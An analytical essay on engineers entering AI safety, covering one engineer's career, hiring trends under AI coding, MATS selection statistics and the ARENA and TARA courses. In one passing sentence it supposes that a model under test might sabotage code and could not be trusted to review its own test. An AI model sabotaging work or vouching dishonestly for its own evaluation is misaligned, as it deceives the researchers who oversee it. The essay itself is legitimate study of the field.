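### One engineer's move, from 2022 to 2026

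Jay Bailey, an engineer from Brisbane, described his move into AI safety in two posts, *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* (2022) and *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. He had a computer science degree from a university ranked around 1,000th in the world and three and a half years of experience, including 18 months at Amazon, but he knew almost no machine learning.

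In mid-2022 Bailey began a six-month study grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks. After agonising for days over how much to ask for, he offered the fund a choice of 50%, 75% or 100% of his pay as a contractor. It gave him 75%, plus money for tutors and computing. He planned to study for about 25 hours a week and managed about 20. Over five months he studied for more than 400 hours, twice Olsson's minimum, although some of that time was part of MATS's online training.

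Bailey showed his plan to people at the labs where he hoped to work and dropped much of the mathematics he had intended to learn first. Halfway through, he switched from reinforcement learning, which had got Ziegler hired, to the type of neural network behind language models. He thinks he probably wouldn't have got into MATS without that switch.

Bailey spent early 2023 at MATS in Berkeley, where at least three others in his cohort were doctoral students at top-20 universities. (MATS's *Jay Bailey* page describes the summer 2022 cohort, but by his own account, his stay ended shortly before GPT-4 was released in March 2023.) He could have worked with Beth Barnes, who tested models for dangerous abilities and whose team was already testing GPT-4. He doubted that governments or companies would pay attention to the results of such tests, so he chose another mentor. He got little done, partly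 because he spent time on mathematics instead of using his engineering strengths.

Bailey then moved into interpretability, which suited him no better. He dropped out of a two-week trial for a second stint at MATS, but he had already accepted six months of funding for an interpretability project with Joseph Bloom, a researcher he had met through his first stint. The project went badly until Bailey stopped attempting the analysis and took over the programming jobs that Bloom kept putting off.

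Bailey uses an example from economics to explain why this worked. Suppose Bloom is five times as productive as Bailey at research and twice as productive at engineering. A programming job that takes Bailey two days would take Bloom one, but in that day Bloom could do research that would take Bailey five days. The pair therefore gets more done if Bailey writes the code, even though Bloom is better at both.

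By late 2023 governments had started to take tests of AI models seriously, and Bailey applied for jobs in that area. He got far in the hiring process at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, and then received an offer from the British government's AI task force, which became the AI Security Institute. He spent 18 months there, and by May 2026 he was head of technology and standards at Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit.

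Bailey took about a year and a half to go from full-time study to a job in the field, while Ziegler took about six weeks. Grants and a stipend covered most of Bailey's time. He had decided to leave the field if he couldn't find a job and failed twice to get funding. Some engineers can move into policy more quickly. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes an engineer who left engineering in 2023 and found a job three months later, having expected to need years.

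### What AI coding has changed

By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, and AI agents carry out some alignment research. Experiments on large models still need large systems, but a researcher who once would have waited for an engineer can now ask an agent to build a tool. Coding agents are good at the small, self-contained jobs that made Bailey useful to Bloom in 2023, so an engineer who followed Bailey's path today would need to offer something else.

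For the same reason, passing the old tests of ability no longer proves much to an employer. An agent can write a textbook learning algorithm and can often fix a bug in PyTorch. Newcomers still learn how the systems work by doing these exercises. In 2025 a reader asked Jones whether he would update his post, and he doesn't appear to have replied.

The best evidence on what employers think is MATS's *AI safety talent needs in 2026*, for which John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Some teams at AI companies told him that their work had "completely changed" in three years, and that agents were starting to build entire features unaided. Senior engineers got far more out of these tools than junior ones, because they noticed when the AI's code was badly designed and told it what to fix. Juniors often accepted whatever it produced, and someone had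 to rewrite it later. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work.

Teichman presents these as impressions from interviews, not measurements, and the tools have improved since. Nobody seems to have checked whether the predictions in MATS's previous report (2024) came true. But employers who expect to need fewer juniors will probably hire fewer, and many people are competing for those jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, in a field of a few thousand workers.

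Career advice has changed too. Ten years ago, 80,000 Hours told many people to learn to code. Its *How to get good at something useful* now calls the question of whether people should learn to code "much more ambiguous". According to *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (2026), engineers who review AI-written code are busier and more valuable than ever.

That advantage may not last. According to a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), the cost of reviewing, fixing and running code is now falling too, which leaves the work of finding out what people need. The programmer Carson Gross, whom Willison also quotes, expects the skill of controlling software complexity to remain at least as valuable as it is today. Both could be right if AI takes over line-by-line checking while people still decide how a system fits together.

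Safety research teams have a further reason to keep engineers who can check the work themselves. A team testing whether a model would sabotage code can't simply trust the same model to review the test. Someone has to understand the test well enough to notice if it measures the wrong thing, and this becomes more important as agents run more of the experiments.

### What employers ask for in 2026

The table compares Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) in San Francisco, the same job in London, METR's *Member of Technical Staff* and *Task Development Engineer*, and the AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer*.

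| Job | Advertised pay | What the employer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment research engineer or scientist | $350,000–500,000, or £260,000–370,000 in London | A bachelor's degree or equivalent, significant engineering experience, some empirical AI research, some familiarity with safety |
| METR, member of technical staff | $286,000–503,000 | Reliable code, high standards of system design, leading large projects |
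| METR, task development engineer | – | Several years on complex software, experience of building hard AI tests |
| AI Security Institute, software engineer | £65,000–145,000 | Production-quality code, Python, communication, teamwork; machine learning skills optional |

Low pay is no longer a general objection to AI safety work, since even METR, a nonprofit, pays starting salaries well above the $222,000 that the median Bay Area engineer earned in 2020. Pay still varies widely between employers. The AI Security Institute's highest salary, excluding its generous pension, is little more than half of Anthropic's lowest salary in London.

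Anthropic and the AI Security Institute don't ask for a doctorate, which is consistent with the earlier call for engineers, but what that call said about machine learning is now less accurate. In 2021 Jones treated research experience as a bonus, while in January 2026 Anthropic wanted alignment engineers who had already contributed to empirical AI research. The comparison exaggerates the change, because Jones was writing about all engineering jobs at Anthropic and the 2026 notice covers one team. Still, an engineer without research experience would have a better chance at the AI Security Institute.

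METR has also merged its applications for research engineers and research scientists into one. In 2021, Jones had described the boundary between the two jobs as dissolving. The merger lets engineers move into research without changing jobs, but it also makes them compete directly with scientists.

In several job notices, employers seek the kinds of judgement that AI coding has made more valuable. METR's task development engineers must check that a test for AI agents is solvable and free of ambiguity that would spoil the result. For its *Security Engineer* job, METR considers it a plus if applicants build with AI agents and understand their limits. Neolithic, a new organisation listed on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, wants engineers to build agents that automate safety research and to work with researchers on whatever is slowing them down.

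Web developers have a clearer role than they did when the engineer in Japan was looking. Apollo Research's *Full-stack Software Engineer (Research team)* (2026) would build tools for reading the records of model tests, including a search for interesting passages and a view that compares two runs. A researcher could ask an agent for a rough version of either, but a team that relies on a tool every day needs someone to maintain it. The AI Security Institute has the same need on a larger scale, and in June 2026 it released parts of its research software for others to use.

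Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed three years of AI safety and security job adverts from the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. Software engineering was a main skill in 758 of them, or 21%. Six AI companies and the AI Security Institute posted 324 of the 758, so a few large employers strongly influence what engineers need to know. Almost half of the 758 also listed research skills, and 30% listed information security. At the AI companies, more adverts listed security (49%) than software engineering (39%), yet few training programmes teach security. An engineer who already knows how to protect computer systems may do better to build on that than to spend months studying machine learning.

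Zurek pooled the three years, so the figures can't show whether demand for engineers rose or fell as AI coding improved. They also leave out jobs that organisations fill privately, and one advert may lead to several hires or none.

The shift towards experience changes who can respond to the call. Engineers usually learn to manage large systems by working for companies that have them, which favours people who already live near those companies or could move there. The AI Security Institute is more open than most, because it considers junior engineers and may be able to hire people of any nationality. But its engineers must work from London or one of six other British towns and cities, so the developer in Japan would still have to move.

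## The MATS coding test and what it predicts

An engineer who wants to enter safety research through MATS has to get past a scoring formula and a coding test. MATS found that in three cohorts, applicants with high test scores were more likely to get in, but mentors didn't rate them more highly afterwards. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support, because mentors never rated the applicants MATS turned away.

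### How the formula treats an engineer

In the central review for summer 2026, the empirical track's composite score combined five marks and ran from 0 to 4:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's past work directly matches the streams they want to join, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

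Software engineering therefore makes up 0.35 × 0.30 = 10.5% of the total. Research skills make up half, and distant experience removes 40% of that half. This can lower an applicant's score by up to 20% of the maximum, almost twice as much as perfect software engineering can add.

Suppose an engineer gets 4 for software engineering, 3 for soft skills and 2 for everything else, including research on databases. The engineer's technical execution score is 2.6, and the composite is 0.60 + 0.91 + 0.45 = 1.96. A student has the same marks except for a 2 in software engineering, and the student's research is directly on alignment. The student's composite is 1.00 + 0.70 + 0.45 = 2.15, which is higher than the engineer's even though the student is no better at research and much worse at software engineering.

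An engineer with no research scores only 2.0 even with full marks for everything else (0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 4). According to MATS, empirical applicants who reached the mentors averaged 2.46. Fourteen others, who averaged 2.55, missed the regular cut-off and got through only because their coding test scores were in the top 10%.

Mentors ranked five of those 14 (36%). MATS concluded that this alternative route had added clear value, since mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the regular way. But that second group's average composite was 0.06, so almost any group would compare well with it. A fairer comparison is with everyone in the track who reached the mentors, 19% of whom were ranked. At that rate, five or more people in a group of 14 would be ranked by chance about one time in ten.

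MATS chose the weights by judgement. Its *Are the composite weights right?* then calculated which weights would best predict the mentors' choices among 480 applicants. The weight on software engineering rose to about 15% and the weight on mathematics from 7% to 23%, while the weight on machine learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero. The new weights raised predictive accuracy only slightly, even though MATS tested them on the same 480 people used to derive them. Changing the relevance penalties made almost no difference. These results concern only whom mentors pick, and mentors may favour people who have already done similar work, as the formula does.

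### What the test predicted

MATS used the same standardised test, from the company CodeSignal, in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared the scores with admission and then with mentors' ratings of the fellows.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the test predicts admission. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher on the test than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, counting a tie as half. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

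MATS compared coding scores with ratings using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It would be 1 if the best coder had the best rating, the second-best coder the second-best rating, and so on. It would be −1 if the order were exactly reversed, and about 0 if coding scores and ratings had no consistent relation.

| Cohort | Applicants | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with ratings |
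|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 57 | −0.11 (−0.36 to 0.16) |
| 8.0 | 894 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 70 | −0.18 (−0.40 to 0.05) |
| 9.0 | 924 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 71 | 0.02 (−0.21 to 0.25) |

(The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. Those for the correlations come from a standard approximation.)

The AUCs are less impressive than they look. Reviewers could probably see the scores, so the test may have predicted their decisions because the reviewers relied on it. MATS also counted anyone caught cheating as scoring zero, which probably raised the AUCs a little.

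The correlations are close to zero. Pooling the three cohorts gives about −0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.05, so among people who got into MATS, better coders clearly didn't get much better ratings.

### Why fellows alone can't settle the question

Coding ability could still matter for this research, because two features of the data could hide a real relation. Fellows' scores cover a narrower range than applicants' scores, which makes a relation harder to detect. The more serious problem is that someone who got in with a low score must have had other strengths, which also help with research and could offset weaker coding.

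A hypothetical fellowship has nine applicants, one for each combination of a coding mark and a research mark from 1 to 3. Each applicant's performance as a fellow would equal their coding mark plus twice their research mark, so coding skill helps. The fellowship admits anyone whose two marks add up to at least 5.

| | Research 1 | Research 2 | Research 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
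| Coding 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 (admitted) |
| Coding 3 | 5 | 7 (admitted) | 9 (admitted) |

Across all nine applicants, average performance rises from 5 to 6 to 7 as the coding mark goes up, with a correlation of 0.43. Among the three admitted, the one with a coding mark of 2 performs at 8 and the two with a mark of 3 also average 8, so the correlation is zero. The coding mark also predicts admission with an AUC of 0.83. A useful test can therefore produce MATS's "paradox", in which the test predicts admission but not performance among those admitted.

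*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a successful application for autumn 2026. The applicant reports scoring 435 out of 600 on a newer coding test, apparently among the lowest scores that people had shared online, and having no machine learning experience on their CV. But they had already written a paper on automated planning and co-written two in mathematics, and they thought an essay about a research idea had won them the interview. If this fellow does well, that will be evidence against the coding test as a predictor of success.

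The same thing may have happened in earlier cohorts. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. The test's correlation with commitment was −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts, which is more consistently negative than chance would normally produce. MATS may have admitted some people for their coding and others for their commitment, which is a likelier explanation than that learning to program makes people care less about AI safety. Strong coders may also have been less committed to begin with, which MATS could check by comparing test scores with the marks reviewers gave all applicants for motivation.

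Selection could be hiding only a limited amount of the test's predictive power. Suppose the selectors' overall judgement correlates at 0.5 with how well applicants would do, which is optimistic. Given the number who got in and the AUCs above, the standard statistical correction puts the test's correlation with performance among all applicants at about 0.1, and probably no higher than about 0.2. MATS would then get only a little information from the test about how well applicants would do.

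MATS also compared its scores with a test it hadn't designed, a five-hour research engineering task that Anthropic and OpenAI gave some applicants to their joint summer 2026 stream. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found that among the 87 people who completed the task, results had a correlation of 0.15 with the coding test (interval −0.08 to 0.36) and 0.05 with the composite. MATS cites this elsewhere as further evidence against the coding test. According to the analysis, however, these 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection, so the correlations would probably be higher among all applicants.

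How well MATS's composite score predicts whether a mentor will rank an applicant depends on which applicants are counted. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 among all empirical applicants and 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. Some of that drop is automatic, since most people with low composites never reached a mentor who could have ranked them. MATS rightly treats 0.68 as the better figure for mentors' choices, but it can't make the same comparison for performance, because only fellows have performance ratings.

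The evidence is good enough for MATS to stop using small differences in coding scores to choose between strong applicants. It doesn't show that MATS could admit weak programmers with no other strengths, so a low pass mark might still be useful. MATS could learn much more by paying a random sample of applicants, including some it would normally reject, to do the five-hour task.

MATS has kept the test but changed it. The autumn 2026 version asked applicants to write checks on a language model's answers and let them use an AI assistant. For winter 2027, MATS describes a three- to five-hour coding assessment for applicants who reach that stage, alongside an assessment of research taste. These tasks sound closer to what safety engineers now do, but MATS has not yet published a comparison of applicants' scores with mentors' ratings.

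### What else predicts good ratings

The rest of the application doesn't predict ratings very well either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined test scores, education, experience and, for the later cohorts, reviewers' marks for things like publications and motivation. Together they explained 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0.

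MATS summarizes this as less than 25%, which is probably about right, although two of its three figures contradict it. The later analyses used around nine features for groups of 67 and 55 fellows. In groups that small, nine meaningless features would appear to explain about 15% of the variation. The usual adjustment for this lowers the figures to roughly 23% and 12%. Application features therefore explain at most about a quarter of the variation among fellows, though selection may make them look less predictive than they are.

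The ratings are also crude. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings. A mentor who likes a fellow's work seems to give higher ratings on everything, including the fellow's commitment. If a fellow writes excellent code for a project that fails, the ratings may not reflect the quality of the code.

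MATS isn't unusual in finding performance hard to predict. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research, and found that none of the information they had on applicants predicted performance, even when they compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. Like MATS, they could observe performance only among people who had been admitted.

Engineering matters more in some research areas than in others. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimated how the marks in the composite affected an applicant's chance of being ranked in each area. The table gives the number by which the odds are multiplied when a mark is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same.

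| Research area | Applicants ranked | Software engineering | Mathematics | Research skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control and oversight | 59 of 627 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 60 of 699 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Interpretability | 41 of 604 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

These estimates are rough because mentors ranked few people in each area and about half of the applicants lacked a full set of marks. Still, the gap between control and interpretability is large enough to help an engineer choose where to apply. Control researchers design safeguards that require a lot of software. Interpretability, where Bailey struggled until he took over the programming, is a harder place for an engineer to start.

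MATS used the same composite score for all these areas. An engineer could therefore fail the central review because of weak research marks and never reach the control mentors who might have wanted them. MATS has suggested giving mentors a separate score for each area, but that would help only if MATS also used those scores to decide which applicants reach the mentors.

### References from inside the field

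MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorted summer 2026 applicants' referees by where they worked. Mentors ranked 49 of the 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation (19.6%), compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Some of the others had no recorded referee, often because they had dropped out or failed early. Excluding them raises the 7.2% to 8.9%, so applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation were still more than twice as likely to be ranked.

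Engineers from ordinary companies are at the other extreme. Of the 296 applicants with a referee in an industry other than AI, mentors ranked 13, or 4.4%.

The reference may not have caused these differences. People with a referee at a safety organisation have usually worked on safety already, so they probably also have better research marks and a higher relevance multiplier. Among applicants who reached the mentors, having such a referee predicted success only weakly, with an AUC of 0.57, and 140 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked had no such referee.

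There is little evidence that a referee's employer helps identify better fellows. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 32 fellows in cohort 9.0 with an insider referee had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. A gap that small could easily be chance. Once MATS accounted for the marks from its central review, knowing the type of referee did not help predict the ratings. Mentors still have a sensible reason to value insider references, since someone who supervises safety research, unlike a manager at a bank, can compare an applicant with others who have tried it.

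The selection problem applies here too, because fellows without an insider referee must have impressed the selectors in some other way. Like a coding score, a referee's employer could be more informative among all applicants than among fellows. MATS nonetheless treated the two results differently, recommending giving the coding test less weight but showing mentors more prominently which applicants have a referee at a safety organisation.

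That combination would be hard on outsiders. An engineer in Lagos can do well on a coding test without knowing anyone in the field, but can't get a reference from a safety researcher without first working with one. Fellowships are a common way to do that, and in a survey of MATS alumni, 21 people said the programme had helped them partly through a reference from their mentor. Getting one fellowship therefore makes the next easier to get, while rejected applicants still have nobody in the field to vouch for them.

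Taking more courses is unlikely to make up for this. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of ways applicants had been involved in AI safety, such as courses and research programmes, barely predicted whether mentors would rank them (AUC 0.53). A better predictor was how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched MATS's reference ordering. Mentors ranked 15% of applicants in the top fifth for agreement and 4% of those in the bottom fifth. Newcomers can learn the field's views by reading, but the measure also disadvantages people who know those views and disagree with them.

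MATS doesn't require experience in AI safety, and its winter 2027 announcement invites people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook". MATS also accepts references from professors and other professionals. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, referees now answer questions on a form instead of writing a letter, which should help referees who don't know what the field expects in a letter. MATS could also let mentors read the answers without seeing where the referee works.

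The assessment of research taste may help outsiders more. In the summer 2026 version, applicants worked through a fictional research problem. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that among the 393 applicants who took the test, their scores predicted mentors' choices about as well as the composite did, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so people with modest research records did about as well on the test as people with strong ones. But applicants took it only after passing the central review, which was too late to help most engineers without research experience. MATS has since moved the test earlier, before applicants choose their streams.

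## Training engineers full time at ARENA and part time at TARA

Engineers who lack the machine learning skills that AI safety employers want can study full time at ARENA, a bootcamp in London, or on Saturdays at TARA, a course in Asian and Pacific cities. TARA uses ARENA's exercises, and participants in both programs report learning a lot. TARA costs its funders far less per person, but it covers only about half the material and offers fewer contacts in the field. Neither program has shown how many of its graduates would have entered AI safety anyway.

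### Five weeks in London

ARENA, short for Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, takes about 30 people at a time. They work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that also houses Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact. Applicants must write good Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. They fill in a form, take a coding test and have an online interview. Those who get in do about eight hours of preparation before they arrive.

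| Week | Subject | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Neural networks | Build and train small networks with the PyTorch library |
| 1 | Language models and interpretability | Write their own version of GPT-2, an early language model, and study how such models work inside |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning | Write programs that learn by trial and error, and learn how developers train chatbots in a similar way |
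| 3 | Testing models | Write a multiple-choice test, run it on current models and build AI agents |
| 4 | Final project | Reproduce the results of a research paper, extend them or try a small project of their own |

Most days start with a lecture, and participants then work through exercises in pairs, taking turns to write code and review it. At the end of the day, they fill in a two-minute form, and software uses the answers to match people with partners they work well with. Pairs that get stuck can use Slack to call over a teaching assistant. After the summer 2026 course, ARENA found that participants were more divided on pair programming than on anything else, though many thought it was the most valuable part.

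The week of the final project also includes careers talks and conversations with past participants who now work in the field. Staff from MATS and Apollo Research gave the talks in summer 2026. For an engineer with no contacts in AI safety, the talks and conversations may matter as much as the project.

ARENA covers travel and living costs but doesn't pay a stipend. An engineer on £60,000 a year who takes five weeks off to attend would either lose about £5,800 in pay before tax or use up most of a year's holiday. In 2024 several participants complained that they had too little notice to arrange the time off. ARENA now gives about six weeks' notice, which is better but still tight for anyone who has to negotiate unpaid leave.

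By the end, a participant who keeps up should be able to build a small language model, train a program that learns by trial and error, and write and run a test of a model's behaviour. Not everyone keeps up, and in summer 2026 some people got through only about half of the interpretability week material.

### Finding out how a model picks a name

To a programmer, a language model is a function that takes some text and returns a score for every word that could come next. (Models work with pieces of words, but each name below is a single piece.) The smallest version of GPT-2 contains 144 "attention heads", subroutines that pass information from earlier words to later ones. A training process, not a programmer, set the numbers that determine what each subroutine does, so there are no comments or variable names to explain them.

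In one ARENA exercise, participants investigate how a language model finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model scores "Mary" higher than "John", so something inside it must respond to John's name appearing twice. Participants try to find which attention heads are responsible.

The participant starts by choosing a number to measure, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Suppose it is 3. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the number falls to −3. The participant then runs the original sentence again and saves the output of every head. Last, they run the changed sentence but overwrite one head's output with the saved version. If the number rises from −3 to 0, that head has restored half of the original behaviour:

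(0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5

A loop over all 144 heads scores each one. Most scores are close to zero, and a few stand out. Programmers do much the same thing when they copy variables from a working run into a failing one to see which carries the bug.

A high score is not conclusive, since a head may just be passing on what an earlier head computed. The researchers who first studied these sentences found a chain of heads in which some detect the repeated name, some steer the model away from it, and others copy the remaining name. As a final project, ARENA suggests looking for similar chains in other tasks.

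*How ARENA course material gets made* explains that the exercise is meant to show people what exploring a model is like. Its author first reproduces a published result and then turns the working code into exercises. Participants therefore solve a problem with a known answer, which makes the method easier to learn but leaves out much of what makes research hard.

### Fewer engineers and more doctoral students

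ARENA numbers its courses and has published a report on each of the five below.

| Course | Participants | Experienced software engineers | Have or are studying for a doctorate | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, autumn 2024 | 33 | 10 (over four years, at top companies) | 4 | – |
| 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | 5 (over one year) | 11 | – |
| 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 6 (over one year) | 7 | 6 |
| 7.0, winter 2026 | 29 | 7 (over one year) | 7 | 10 |
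| 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 4 (over one year) | 12 | 7 |

The count of experienced engineers for ARENA 4.0 leaves out anyone with two or three years of experience, whereas later counts include them. By the later definition, 4.0 had at least ten experienced engineers and probably more, so their share fell from at least 30% in 4.0 to 18% in 5.0. The changes since then amount to two or three people and could easily be chance.

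ARENA says the fall was not deliberate and suggests it happened because selectors placed a high value on substantial engagement with AI safety. That makes sense, because a doctoral student can choose a thesis topic related to safety, while an engineer at a bank has to engage with it in the evenings. ARENA also advertises in what it calls "relatively narrow channels", such as the 80,000 Hours job board, to reach people who already know about the subject, so an engineer who has never heard of AI safety is unlikely to see the advert.

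In ARENA's summer 2026 course, only one participant was working as a software engineer on arrival, compared with seven in the previous course. Eight were in AI safety jobs or fellowships or had recently left one, and another eight were doctoral students. ARENA is pleased with the mix, and a particle physicist may well be as useful to the field as a programmer, but the course now mostly trains people who weren't working as engineers when they arrived, despite having "engineer" in its name.

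In the three courses with figures on gender, 23 of 82 participants (28%) were women, almost the same as their share of the people who passed selection at MATS. ARENA drew attention to the rise from six women in 6.0 to ten in 7.0, but the number fell to seven in 8.0, and changes this small don't show a trend. The reports don't give the number of women who applied, so nobody outside ARENA can compare selection rates.

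### How much participants learn

Since 5.0, ARENA has asked participants to rate their own skills out of ten before the course and on the last day. The table gives both averages, along with participants' estimates of how long they would have taken to learn everything on their own.

| Course | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Testing models | Weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
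| 5.0 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 10.8 |
| 7.0 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 9.4 |
| 8.0 | 3.7 to 6.3 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 9.6 |

(In 4.0, ARENA asked about specific tasks only at the end and on a seven-point scale, so those answers can't show a gain.)

ARENA surveyed everyone who finished 7.0 and 8.0, and response rates were high, although a few people skipped individual questions. The figures exclude the one person who left 8.0 partway through.

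The gains are large and consistent, but they measure confidence. Someone who has just spent a week on reinforcement learning will feel better at it, and a grateful participant may give too high a rating. Beginners also often overrate themselves at the start because they don't know how much there is to learn, which makes the gain look smaller than it was. Some participants in ARENA 6.0 reported having done this. When ARENA later asked participants in 7.0 how accurate their first ratings were, roughly equal numbers thought they had been too high, too low and about right, so this bias probably doesn't change the averages much.

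Giving participants a short coding task before the course and again at the end would settle most of these doubts. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, and its exercises come with automatic checks, so the task would need little new material.

The estimates of time saved can help engineers decide what to study at home. Participants in ARENA 8.0 thought that learning the week of reinforcement learning material alone would have taken them 3.3 weeks, but that the week on testing models would have taken only 1.3. An engineer who wants to test models for a living could learn that part of the course from ARENA's free materials and lose little time.

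However, these estimates assume that people would finish, and many wouldn't. One participant in ARENA 8.0 said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all, rather than learning faster.

### Jobs on the last day

ARENA also asks about jobs on the last day, which is too early to learn much. Four of the 33 participants in ARENA 4.0 had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, as did four of 27 in 6.0. Eight of 28 in 5.0 had offers of jobs or doctoral places, and six of 26 in 8.0 had jobs. In 7.0, four people were applying for jobs and none reported a confirmed full-time job.

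Most of these jobs weren't a result of the course. ARENA acknowledges that most of the eight people in 5.0, and all six in 8.0, already had their offers when they arrived. They came to prepare for those jobs, which may be a good use of a place but isn't a career change. The clearest effects are much smaller, with two people in 8.0 and one in 7.0 in hiring processes that came about because they were at LISA.

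Nearly everyone else was applying or planned to. Since ARENA selects people who are likely to pursue AI safety, that would probably have been true without the course. ARENA could ask its graduates again after a year, as TARA has done.

### What a place costs

A reader of the report on ARENA 4.0 complained that it didn't mention money, so nobody could tell whether the program was good value. ARENA had described the course as a comparatively low-cost way for people to find out whether the work suited them. The reader replied that five weeks with all expenses paid didn't sound cheap next to a weekend at an Apart Research hackathon.

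ARENA answered, without giving a figure, that it was among the most cost-effective technical courses in AI safety because it chose able people, paid no stipends and had good results. It also pointed out, correctly, that a hackathon offers a first taste of research but can't teach in a weekend the skills that ARENA teaches over several weeks. The reader was right that a hackathon is a cheaper way to test one's interest, since Apart spends roughly $40 to $70 per place. But paying no stipends doesn't make ARENA's course cheaper overall, because participants bear that cost through lost pay.

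Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895, and its *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records one of £817,200. Neither notice names the courses the money was for. Another reader assumed that the 2024 grant paid for ARENA 4.0, which would be roughly £7,450 for each of the 33 participants, but ARENA doesn't appear to have confirmed this.

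The 2025 grant is easier to match to particular iterations of the programme, because ARENA describes 7.0 as part of its "2025 grant period". If that period also covered 5.0 and 6.0, the grant comes to about £9,700 for each of the 84 participants. Some of the money probably paid for creating exercises that anyone can use for free, so the teaching alone would have cost less.

### Exercises or research

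*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* gives the most detailed criticism of the teaching. Its author, a former ARENA participant and teaching assistant who was by then a research manager at MATS, argues that the exercises are small and have one right answer, whereas a researcher has to decide what to test, set up the computing and judge whether a result means anything. The proposal would make completing the existing exercises an entry requirement and replace the taught weeks with four one-week research projects.

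The author also suspects that ARENA works mainly by marking the people it admits as promising, whatever they learn there. The evidence is that many participants have already done safety research, and that at least four people from ARBOx, a two-week version of the course, went on to leading fellowships.

ARENA's programme lead replied that the success of ARBOx could equally show that a structured course makes people better applicants. He also doubted that enough people would work through the exercises alone to fill the new programme. An ARBOx organiser agreed, and thought that much of what participants gained was confidence and a sense of direction. This might explain why a two-week course can help so much.

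The critic accepted that ARENA is better than nothing but asked whether four research projects would be better still. That probably depends on the participant. Someone who has already finished a fellowship, as several people on the summer 2026 course had, would get more from the projects. An engineer who has never trained a neural network would spend most of a one-week project confused.

Signalling is a weaker explanation than it seems, because when MATS analysed its applicants, the number of courses and other AI safety activities on their record barely predicted whom mentors chose. ARENA might count for more than an average course, and even a pure signal could help an engineer who has no referee in the field. But a pure signal would put one newcomer ahead of another without making anyone better at research.

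The case for change is stronger now that AI coding agents are good at exercises like these. Training in working with agents was among the topics that ARENA 8.0 participants most often asked for. ARENA has begun to make the change the critic wanted by adding a hackathon, so participants now have two chances to run their own project.

### Fourteen Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, is for people who can't leave a job, a degree or a family for five weeks. TARA's paper *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes the first cohort, which ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met in person every Saturday from 9:30 to 5:00. One teaching assistant taught both cities online, and participants wrote code with a different partner each week.

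Each Saturday covered roughly one day of ARENA. At that pace the full course would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers shortened it. TARA spent three weeks on the basics of neural networks, five on language models and interpretability, three on testing models and three on a project. It left out reinforcement learning, which several participants wished had been included. The omission mattered because ARENA's participants think they would need about three weeks to learn the subject alone. TARA's participants also studied for an average of three hours and 25 minutes a week outside the Saturday sessions.

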